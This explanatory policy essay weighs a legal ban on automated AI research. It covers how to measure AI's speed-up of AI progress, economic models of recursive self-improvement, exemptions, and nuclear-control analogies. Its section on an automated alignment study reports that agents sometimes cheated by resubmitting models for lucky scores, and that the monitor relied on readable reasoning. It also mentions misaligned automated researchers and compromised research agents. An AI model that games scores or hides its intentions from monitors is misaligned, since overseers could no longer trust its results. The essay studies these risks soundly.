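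Cotra still seems to have the stronger argument, because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. A company that measures a factor of 1.9, sees AI's contribution growing and knows of nothing likely to stop it should probably expect to reach 2. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

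McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had met the threshold. He wrote on 5 November that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Until a company publishes such an analysis, outsiders debating whether it has met its own threshold have to rely on data that the company controls.

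### Which measure could trigger a law?

A measure that triggers a legal duty or a ban has to be accurate even when the company wants a different result, which rules out staff surveys. Anthropic's employees had little reason to lower their answers to a Slack poll, but they would have one if a high average could shut down their project. The share of code written by AI is also easy to manipulate, because a company could have engineers retype an agent's code or split the same work into more or fewer lines.

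Randomised trials give better evidence of whether AI causes a speed-up. A regulator could require a developer to withhold AI from a random sample of research tasks and compare how long tasks take with and without it. If the regulator drew the tasks from the company's full list, staff could not hold back the ones where AI helps most, which is the kind of selection that made METR's follow-up unreliable. But the trial would measure only the speed-up on tasks, and someone would still have to estimate how much that sped up overall progress. Staff would also know which tasks were in the trial, and could make AI look less useful by working more slowly on the tasks where they had it.

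Capability indices come closest to measuring what supporters of a ban fear, but they detect it late, because it takes several new models to show that a trend has become steeper. METR's finding covers about a year, so by the time anyone outside the company could confirm the doubling, Anthropic had already made the extra year of progress. The result also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company on trial could hire an expert to defend the low end.

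*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes that companies and outside organisations track a wider set of indicators. Some would show how far automation has gone, such as how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital, including computing, rather than people. Others would show its effects, including whether capabilities are advancing faster than safety and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper also proposes recording incidents in which AI systems subvert the research they are doing.

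One advantage of using spending and researchers' time as legal measures is that companies already keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them. If a developer's bill for running research agents grew tenfold in a year while its research payroll stayed flat, that would be a good reason to look more closely, though not proof that research had sped up. Total spending on chips would be a worse measure because it also rises when a company simply trains bigger models.

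Lawmakers could use an estimated acceleration to trigger duties that do little harm if the estimate is wrong, such as admitting inspectors or reporting every month. The trigger could be set at 1.5 times, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, and the regulator would need to show only that the company had probably passed it. A criminal ban needs to be based on a fact that a company can know in advance and a prosecutor can prove. The computing power used for experiments chosen by AI fits that requirement better than any estimate of speed.

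Even the milder trigger would require a right of access to company data. METR got its data because Anthropic invited it in, and a company would have much less reason to do so if it expected the result to restrict its research.

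## Would a ban close the main route to superintelligence?

If AI doubles the pace of AI progress once and the pace then holds steady, banning automated research would delay superintelligence by a limited amount of time. Supporters of a ban expect recursive self-improvement to keep raising the pace. A simple economic model shows when that would happen, and how fast progress would be if only people did the research.

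### A model of the loop

The model describes software efficiency, *S*, or how much AI a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips. When *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. Research effort, *E*, combines the researchers with the computing power for their experiments. The growth rate of software efficiency is

*c* × *S*⁻ᵇ × *E*ᵃ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If *a* is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *S* halves the growth rate unless effort rises to compensate. The ratio *a*/*b* is the returns to research, or *r*.

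Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time *S* doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles too. Putting *S* in place of *E* gives a growth rate of *c* × *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. This rises with *S* only if *a* is greater than *b*, which means *r* is above 1.

If *b* is 1 and *a* is 1.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.2, which raises it by about 15%, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *a* is instead 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power −0.3, which lowers it by about 19%, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though AI is still doing all the research.

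If only people do the research, efficiency grows at a steady rate when growth in their effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That happens when *b* times the growth rate of *S* equals *a* times the growth rate of human effort, so efficiency's growth rate settles at *r* times that of human effort.

Human-led progress slows sharply if effort stops growing. If *b* is 1, a field that had been tripling its efficiency every year would improve it only about 12-fold over the next ten years, instead of 59,000-fold.

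The best reason to think automated research is the main route to superintelligence is that a developer could add AI researchers much faster than human ones. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A developer with capable AI researchers could run 20 times as many of them within hours by taking chips away from other work.

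### Estimates of the returns to research

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *b* is 1, efficiency has to double about 17 times before it is growing ten times as fast when *r* is 1.2, but fewer than four times when *r* is 1.9.

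Chan and colleagues calculate that if estimates like these are right and there is no other bottleneck, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that *r* is about 1. They start from the result for human research, in which efficiency grows *r* times as fast as effort, so *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. As far as they can tell, efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. But the studies they list give estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small pre-training runs to tenfold for the whole development process. If effort tripled each year, those figures would imply an *r* from 0.4 to 2.1.

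All these estimates also rely on data from years when people did most of the research. AI systems doing the research might waste more or less effort on poor ideas than people do, which would change *r*.

The loop could also start to sustain itself before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this that depends on *r*, on how much software improvements raise AI's capabilities, and on how much those gains in capability add to research effort. Using published figures for the first two, they find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive.

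Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower than 9%.

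However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they expect the gain per point to be increasing. In October 2026, staff using Anthropic's newest internal model reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier. If the new model scored five points higher than the old one, that doubling works out to 15% a point, right at the threshold. But if AI speeds up only half of the work, the same doubling raises the overall pace by about 8%, or less than 2% a point. So nobody can tell from the staff's answers whether the loop is about to sustain itself or is nowhere near doing so.

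On this model, the acceleration could become self-sustaining while people still did a good part of the research. A ban on only fully autonomous self-improvement, such as the one Bengio proposes, would not yet apply.

### What could stop the loop?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, thought a thousandfold leap in AI capabilities within a year was possible, according to Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*. He estimated that only a few dozen top researchers might be behind the biggest innovations in AI, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI at that level. The article also cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which put the likely speed-up from automating AI research at between two and 20 times.

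Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, objected in the same article that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. That objection is much weaker now, since Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The objections that have lasted are about things that better programming can't supply.

One limit on AI research is computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A company with enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month can run only 1,000, even if it has a million AI researchers. The researchers could choose experiments more wisely, but beyond some point extra researchers would add almost nothing.

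The usual reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also test an idea on small models and extrapolate to large ones. The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which nobody has established. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments do have to grow in proportion, then on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

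Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive and suggest that companies could run experiments or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, a ban on automated AI research would prevent less acceleration.

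Another obstacle is that some research can't happen in parallel, because a researcher often needs the result of one experiment to design the next. In the model, this makes *a* smaller. If *a* is 0.5, a hundred times as much effort produces only ten times the growth. Past some point, more researchers may not help at all, which a formula with a fixed exponent can't represent. Automated researchers could get around part of this by thinking faster, but they would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

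The Oxford philosopher Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this waiting time largely determines how explosive the loop can be. Simple models with *r* above 1 predict that efficiency will become infinite by a particular date because they assume that each improvement feeds back instantly. Ord shows that this can't happen if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvements are. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while, and then level off as AI approached some limit.

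Progress can still be very fast even if each cycle has a minimum length. If a cycle takes a month and makes software 30% more efficient, efficiency rises 23-fold in a year, compared with threefold in a normal year. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, which would slow the loop, but developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three co-authors modelled this and found that an explosion was still possible in principle if AI took over enough of both software and hardware research fast enough. Their result doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and data on which tasks will remain difficult are lacking.

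Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce a brief growth spurt. If two parts of a training process cost the same and AI could improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law it could at most halve the total cost. Further savings would have to come from the other part.

Faster growth in efficiency might not lead to superintelligence either. A company whose software became a thousand times more efficient could run a thousand times as many AI workers without any of them being more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the modelled outcome a "labour explosion", but adds that those workers could also research how to make AI more intelligent. They might still struggle to improve abilities that are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, AI progress is more likely to speed up on easily checked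 tasks, such as optimising code, than on all tasks.

*From AGI to ASI* points out that AI systems that improve each other need a way to tell whether a change has made them generally more intelligent, and nobody knows how to design such a test for abilities beyond the human level. With a bad test, self-improvement could stall or produce systems that are good only at passing the test.

These objections make endless acceleration unlikely, but none of them rules out several years of progress happening in one, and that possibility is enough to worry supporters of a ban.

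### Routes that stay open

A ban on automated research would leave developers free to build larger models. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of methods threefold. Together, these increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) about 11-fold a year. A ban would most directly affect the improvement in methods.

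The table shows how long a millionfold increase in effective compute would take, based on these figures. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, so the millionfold target is only for comparison.

| Research on methods | Years if spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | Years if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes methods improve ten times as fast | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| AI makes methods improve twice as fast | 3.9 | 5.3 |
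| People improve methods threefold a year | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| Methods stop improving | 10.5 | 34 |

If automated research would have doubled the pace, and spending keeps growing, a ban delays the target by a little under two years. If it would have made methods improve ten times as fast, and spending stays flat, the delay is eight years. A ban causes a longer delay when spending is flat because methods then account for more of the progress.

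Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, since 5.7 years of that would multiply it by nearly 190. But part of the growth pays for itself, because more capable models earn more money, which buys more chips to train even more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues model this economic loop and show that it could in principle sustain an acceleration without any improvement in methods. It would be slower than the software loop, because companies have to sell something and then build data centres, but a ban on automated research wouldn't stop it.

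Larger training runs alone might not be enough to reach superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* reports a fairly broad consensus that today's methods can't reach even human-level general intelligence without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with a human-written design that did not change as it learned. It had the advantage that every finished game has a clear result. A ban would allow a similar approach wherever a program can check the answers.

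People could also find the missing methods themselves. The threefold yearly gain in the table holds only if human research keeps its recent pace, but staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company with 2,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would have more than 100 million after ten years. More computing power for experiments could make up for some of the shortfall in staff. Human-led progress would probably still slow as hiring slowed, and a ban would then delay superintelligence for longer than the table suggests.

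A breakthrough could make that forecast wrong. According to *From AGI to ASI*, most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes, with a minority from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Large numbers of automated researchers would be good at finding small changes, so a ban would slow those the most. A breakthrough may need only a few people with a good idea. Breakthroughs are also nearly impossible to predict, according to the paper, so the next one could come early in a ban.

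Better chips are another route to superintelligence. A law that restricts only research on training methods would still let AI design chips, and AI running on faster chips could design the next ones sooner. Ord describes an early version of this loop by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, someone has to build factories and manufacture each new chip, so the later doublings could not be nearly that fast. Over a decade or more, however, AI-designed chips could undo much of the delay gained by banning software research.

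Superintelligence might also come from many AI systems working together, just as a large company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a fully automated company of human-level systems might outperform any human organisation. The systems could exchange information much faster than people can, and a single AI manager could talk to every worker at once. But they might also think alike and repeat each other's mistakes, and the paper leaves open how much near-identical systems gain by cooperating.

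Once a company has a human-level model, it could run more copies of it and give them ordinary commercial work. The company as a whole might become superintelligent this way without further research on training, and so without breaking a ban on automated AI research. Only a separate ban on superintelligence, such as the one in ControlAI's draft law, would cover this case.

Better methods make large models, new chips and groups of agents cheaper to run, so a ban on automated research would slow all these routes to some extent, but it would not block any of them.

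### The pace under a ban

METR's findings at Anthropic allow a rough estimate of what a ban would have done in October 2026. METR attributed 80% of the company's speed-up to AI. Without that share, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of 1.9 times, and the progress it could make in a year at October's speed would have taken about 19 months.

The remaining pace varies fairly little across METR's confidence interval. At the low end, 1.5, removing 80% of the increase leaves 1.1 times the earlier pace, and at the high end, 2.8, it leaves 1.4 times. The loss varies much more, from about a quarter of Anthropic's speed to about half. If AI caused only half of the increase, the company would have kept about 1.45 times its earlier pace.

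A real ban would probably have slowed Anthropic less than this at first, because the calculation removes everything AI contributed, including help with ordinary coding that many versions of a ban would allow. The company could also have used the freed computing power for larger training runs or for experiments designed by people. The amount of computing power freed may be large in future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, although Cunningham and colleagues think that such spending was probably still small compared with spending on pay and experiments.

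The estimate also describes a single moment. AI's contribution was growing, so a ban passed a year later might remove much more. Supporters want to act before the loop takes off, so they would have to accept a ban whose immediate benefit looks modest. Sceptics can fairly answer that only this modest benefit has been measured, and that any larger one depends on *r*, which could be above or below 1.

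### Delay or prevention?

A ban on automated research alone would most likely delay superintelligence, perhaps by several years, rather than prevent it. To prevent it, the ban would have to last indefinitely, and people would have to be unable to build superintelligence without automated researchers. They could be unable to if ideas become harder to find so quickly that human research stalls, and if building larger models with existing methods is not enough. Both are possible, but a government that relied on them would be assuming that thousands of well-funded researchers will fail.

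The length of the delay depends mainly on how much automated research would have sped up progress. If *r* is well above 1 and experiments can stay small, the ban could prevent an explosion that would have taken a year or two, leaving human researchers to make the same progress over a decade or more. If *r* is below 1, or chips for experiments soon run short, automated research would speed up progress only temporarily, and banning it would delay superintelligence by a few years at most. MIRI's draft treaty would cause a longer delay in either case, because it also caps training runs and restricts human research on AI methods.

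The ban would also have to cover enough developers. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, measures how much further improvement each AI improvement produces in the next development cycle, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If this figure is above 1, gains build on each other. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can pass this threshold together even when none does so alone, because they learn from each other's discoveries.

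Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company could sustain this process alone, but together they produce 1.1 units for every unit they start with. A law that limited each company's automated research separately, for example with a monthly allowance of computing power, could therefore leave the industry accelerating. The same could happen between countries that share research but set separate limits.

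A temporary ban could also make the acceleration it postpones more sudden. If computing power kept growing at the rate given in *From AGI to ASI*, the world would have more than 700 times as much after five years, and developers would have larger and probably more capable models. If the ban then collapsed, automated research would start with a far bigger workforce and far more chips for experiments than it has today. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting the growth of computing power as well, or by ending the ban in stages.

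## How much useful work would a ban stop?

A ban on automated AI research would stop some useful work, however the law defined such research. It would affect ordinary programming that also serves AI development, research that makes AI cheaper or more reliable without aiming at more capable models, and research on safety. Safety research is probably the smallest of these, but its loss is the critics' strongest objection, because some developers are counting on AI to work out how to keep superintelligence under control.

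### What adoption figures suggest

Several leading AI developers report that AI writes most of their new code, according to Sarma and colleagues, and at Anthropic its share was more than 80% in May 2026. A ban on AI-written research code would affect a smaller share, because these figures also include code for apps, billing systems and everything else a software company needs. If a fifth of Anthropic's code served AI research, the ban would have covered about 16% of the code the company merged that month.

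A broad law could cover more, because a lot of other code serves research indirectly. One database might store both customers' chats and experiment results, so an agent that repairs it helps with both. People could still write the banned code by hand, so a company could still get the software, but it would take longer.

The closest figure for research is the 26% of research and development tasks that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026. It doesn't show how many of those tasks concerned safety or efficiency. If 40% of the company's tasks concerned efficiency and reliability, 10% concerned safety, and Claude led the same share of each, a ban on AI-led research would have stopped efficiency and reliability work amounting to about 10% of all research tasks, and safety work amounting to under 3%. These are rough guesses about one company, and they would go out of date quickly. Claude led under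 1% of tasks in February, so a law passed in 2027 might stop several times as much work as one passed in August 2026.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would restrict efficiency research, such as finding a way for a chatbot to answer with half the electricity. Scher and colleagues later narrowed the wording to training methods that would greatly raise capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to develop general-purpose AI. That version would probably allow the more efficient chatbot.

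Supporters of a ban have a good reason to include efficiency research. Models that use less compute let a developer run more automated researchers on the same chips, so even a team that only wants to cut its electricity bill can speed up recursive self-improvement.

### The same tool in medicine and chip design

A research agent is useful because it can write a program, run it, read the results and decide what to change. A chip designer needs the same skills to test circuits in simulation, and a medical researcher needs them to look for patterns in patients' scans. Medical researchers also train neural networks, for example to spot tumours, so a developer couldn't remove a model's ability to train networks without making it less useful for medicine.

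Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that technologies have always helped to produce more of themselves. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. The essay calls this "weak recursion" and distinguishes it from "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor. The essay supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because more capable systems could transform biomedicine.

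Hospitals could keep using existing models under a ban on automated AI research, and Scher and colleagues' agreement explicitly permits research on medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The main harm to medicine would be a longer wait for better models. Based on the estimate from METR's findings, each year of progress at Anthropic's October pace would be delayed by about seven months. That is short for most purposes, but some patients would die waiting for a treatment that a better model could have helped to find.

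Suppose a law stopped developers from giving research agents to their own researchers but let them sell the agents to everyone else. A start-up could buy access, have the agents look for better training methods, and sell the methods to the developer. To prevent this, the law would have to cover everyone who does AI research, and developers would probably have to monitor what their customers do.

The law would also change what developers do with their best models. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer in 2025 expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. One reason was that chips are scarce. One interviewee thought $100,000 of computing power used for research might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If companies couldn't use their models for AI research,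 they would have more reason to use the chips to serve customers. The public would get better access to the most capable models, but the extra revenue would help pay for larger training runs.

Under a ban, an AI company's payments team could use agents, but its training team could not. Banks keep a similar barrier between staff who advise on takeovers and staff who trade shares. An AI company would find this harder because its teams share a lot of code.

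### The plan to automate safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A now-disbanded OpenAI team aimed to automate this research, and Scher and colleagues describe the same goal as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team. If AI speeds up work on capabilities, human safety researchers may fall behind unless AI speeds up their work too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised this problem.

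Alignment research is also short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Hyperdimensional's essay argues that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on AI, and that the path to safety without it would be "far rockier, perhaps impossible". Most versions of a ban would still allow some of the essay's examples, such as using one AI to watch another for signs of misbehaviour, because that isn't research on how to train models. Using AI to find better ways of training models to behave well is much closer to what a ban would prohibit.

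### Anthropic's August 2026 study

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI can do this work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models whose parameters anyone can download. These included deception, helping with harmful requests, making unsupported claims, agreeing with whatever the user believes (sycophancy), and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking).

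Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see each other's scores and code before they tried again. Another AI read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

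A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a method that raises a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70% closes half the gap. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even one test. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

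For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

This comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents typically tried about 150 methods and kept the highest scorer, which was partly lucky because the scores were noisy. The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas. Another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), calls the human ideas "one-shot". In a chart on deception in Anthropic's own summary, the agents close 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average. The agents' best method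 did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, as developers would need if each generation of AI is to align the next. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The released version scored 72%. However, the two models were nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is little evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself. The result also covers only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

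The main experiment has other limits. Agents can't work this way on failures too rare or too new to have a test. Nobody checked whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning. The checks for lost ability were also loose. According to Chen and colleagues, instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the check was designed to catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

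The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, and none of these became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal when it plans to cheat, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

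### Why supporters of a ban distrust AI's safety work

Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early automated researchers may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Automated researchers might also be misaligned, in which case people would need some way to get honest work out of them.

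In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't secretly working against anyone. Capability researchers can usually measure whether a change worked, but alignment researchers can't safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and people often misjudge it. AI trained to win human approval would then tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

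Studies done by AIs are also more likely to share errors. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If copies of one AI did all ten and tended to make the same mistakes, the chance could be as high as 10%.

Chen and colleagues chose problems with public tests partly to avoid the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Their study is good evidence that AI can reduce failures people already know how to measure, but it doesn't show whether AI can do the rest of alignment research.

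A ban's effect on safety depends on whether automation speeds up safety research more than capability research. Suppose automation doubled the speed of capability research and made safety research 1.5 times as fast. Developers would then reach any given level of capability having done 25% less safety research than if people did all the work, and a ban on automating both would make the world safer. If automation instead tripled the speed of safety research, developers would reach that level having done 50% more safety research, and a ban would prevent that gain. Chen and colleagues, who are trying to automate alignment, worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their concern modestly supports a ban.

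### When safety research makes models more capable

Ideally, a law would stop automated capability research and allow automated safety research. But methods that make models safer often make them more capable too. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop training on human feedback as a way to make AI do what people want, and it became one of the techniques that made chatbots useful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

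Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one has the same problem, because any method that scored well was also a better way to train a strong model.

The August study is more mixed. Its methods seem to have made the small models slightly worse at following instructions. But an AI that does research would do it better if it stopped gaming its tests, so the 96% result on reward hacking could help people build more capable models. Anthropic has also published the code that runs the agents. If someone replaced the safety tests with tests of mathematics and programming, the same agents could search for ways to make models more capable.

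### Three ways to write an exemption

A ban could protect some useful work by listing permitted uses, so that a drug company, for example, would know its work is legal. Scher and colleagues' agreement permits research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Under Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the executive council could authorise exceptions to the training limits by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

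Research for a permitted use can produce a discovery with other uses. A team training a drug-discovery model might find a method that improves every kind of model. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding research that advances "general cognitive capabilities", but inspectors would then have to judge each project instead of relying on the list of permitted uses. If the list includes safety research, developers also have an incentive to describe as much of their work as possible that way.

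The agreement also has inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. This rule is easier to enforce because inspectors can compare the training code with a list of methods. It would stop a developer from openly using a new discovery in those runs, but agents could still make the discovery in smaller experiments.

A second option is to license named projects. Britain regulates animal experiments this way, with project licences that last up to five years and specify the purpose of the work and the permitted procedures. A licence for AI research might let agents work on ten named failures in models below a certain size. The Controlled category in MIRI's treaty would work similarly, and Article IV has an approval process for medium-sized training runs. The developer has to submit all the training code and an estimate of the computing power, and inspectors can pause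 the run if they see worrying behaviour. If the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days, the run is approved. A licence for automated research would have to cover a whole search, because developers couldn't wait 30 days for a decision on each of the 1,601 methods in the August study.

Knowledge could leak from a licensed project because inspectors can't make researchers forget what their agents found. If a licensed safety project discovers a cheaper way to train models, the licence could forbid the developer from using it elsewhere, but to enforce this the regulator would have to prove where a later improvement came from. Licensed agents would also remain a security risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems.

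The third design restricts nothing below a size threshold. Article IV requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. A half-hour experiment like those in the August study uses roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so all 1,601 experiments together would use about 10²¹ FLOP. Safety research on small models could continue without any paperwork.

Capability research on small models could continue under a ban, and people could then apply the results to large ones. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, enough for about 23,000 half-hour, single-chip experiments a month. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the agreement also restricts research directly because limits on training alone aren't enough.

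A size threshold could also stop some of the most important safety research. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. The effect on research with large models depends on whether the law limits the size of the training run or of the model. The winning method for aligning Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples. Even if the model had a trillion parameters and each example had 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is far below the treaty's threshold, but a limit on model size could forbid the same experiment.

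A regulator could combine a low threshold for small experiments with licences for safety research on large models. The licence might require the developer to submit each method the agents find, so that the regulator can check whether it makes models more capable before the developer uses it in a frontier model. These checks would need to be much more precise than those in the August study, which were so small that they could miss a drop of 11 points or a gain of about the same size.

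## What do nuclear fuel controls show about banning a precursor?

Governments have tried since 1946 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling how countries make nuclear fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment raises the percentage, and the same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Governments have rarely managed to ban enrichment and have mostly allowed it under inspection. Inspection has worked fairly well, largely because inspectors can weigh uranium. An AI treaty could use much of this system to control chips, but very little of it to control research.

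### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946, a US government committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson asked five advisers how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the science. The State Department published their proposal as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

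The advisers unanimously rejected a treaty that would outlaw the bomb and rely on inspectors to enforce it. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are nearly the same, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single enrichment plant of the time would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. The advisers doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and be unable to find a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

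The State Department report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium (the other main bomb material) and research on nuclear explosives. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under light supervision. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The report argued that an operation "that should not be going on at all" is far easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one.

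The advisers thought this could work because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. They wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if scientists could soon extract atomic energy from clay or iron.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move. It classed some power reactors as safe because their fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with material that made it unsuitable for bombs, but warned that better bomb designs might get around this. The United States later announced that in 1962 it had exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a lot of the isotopes that make plutonium harder to use in bombs. Part of the safe list had therefore become doubtful within 16 years, even though the field's basic physics was already well understood.

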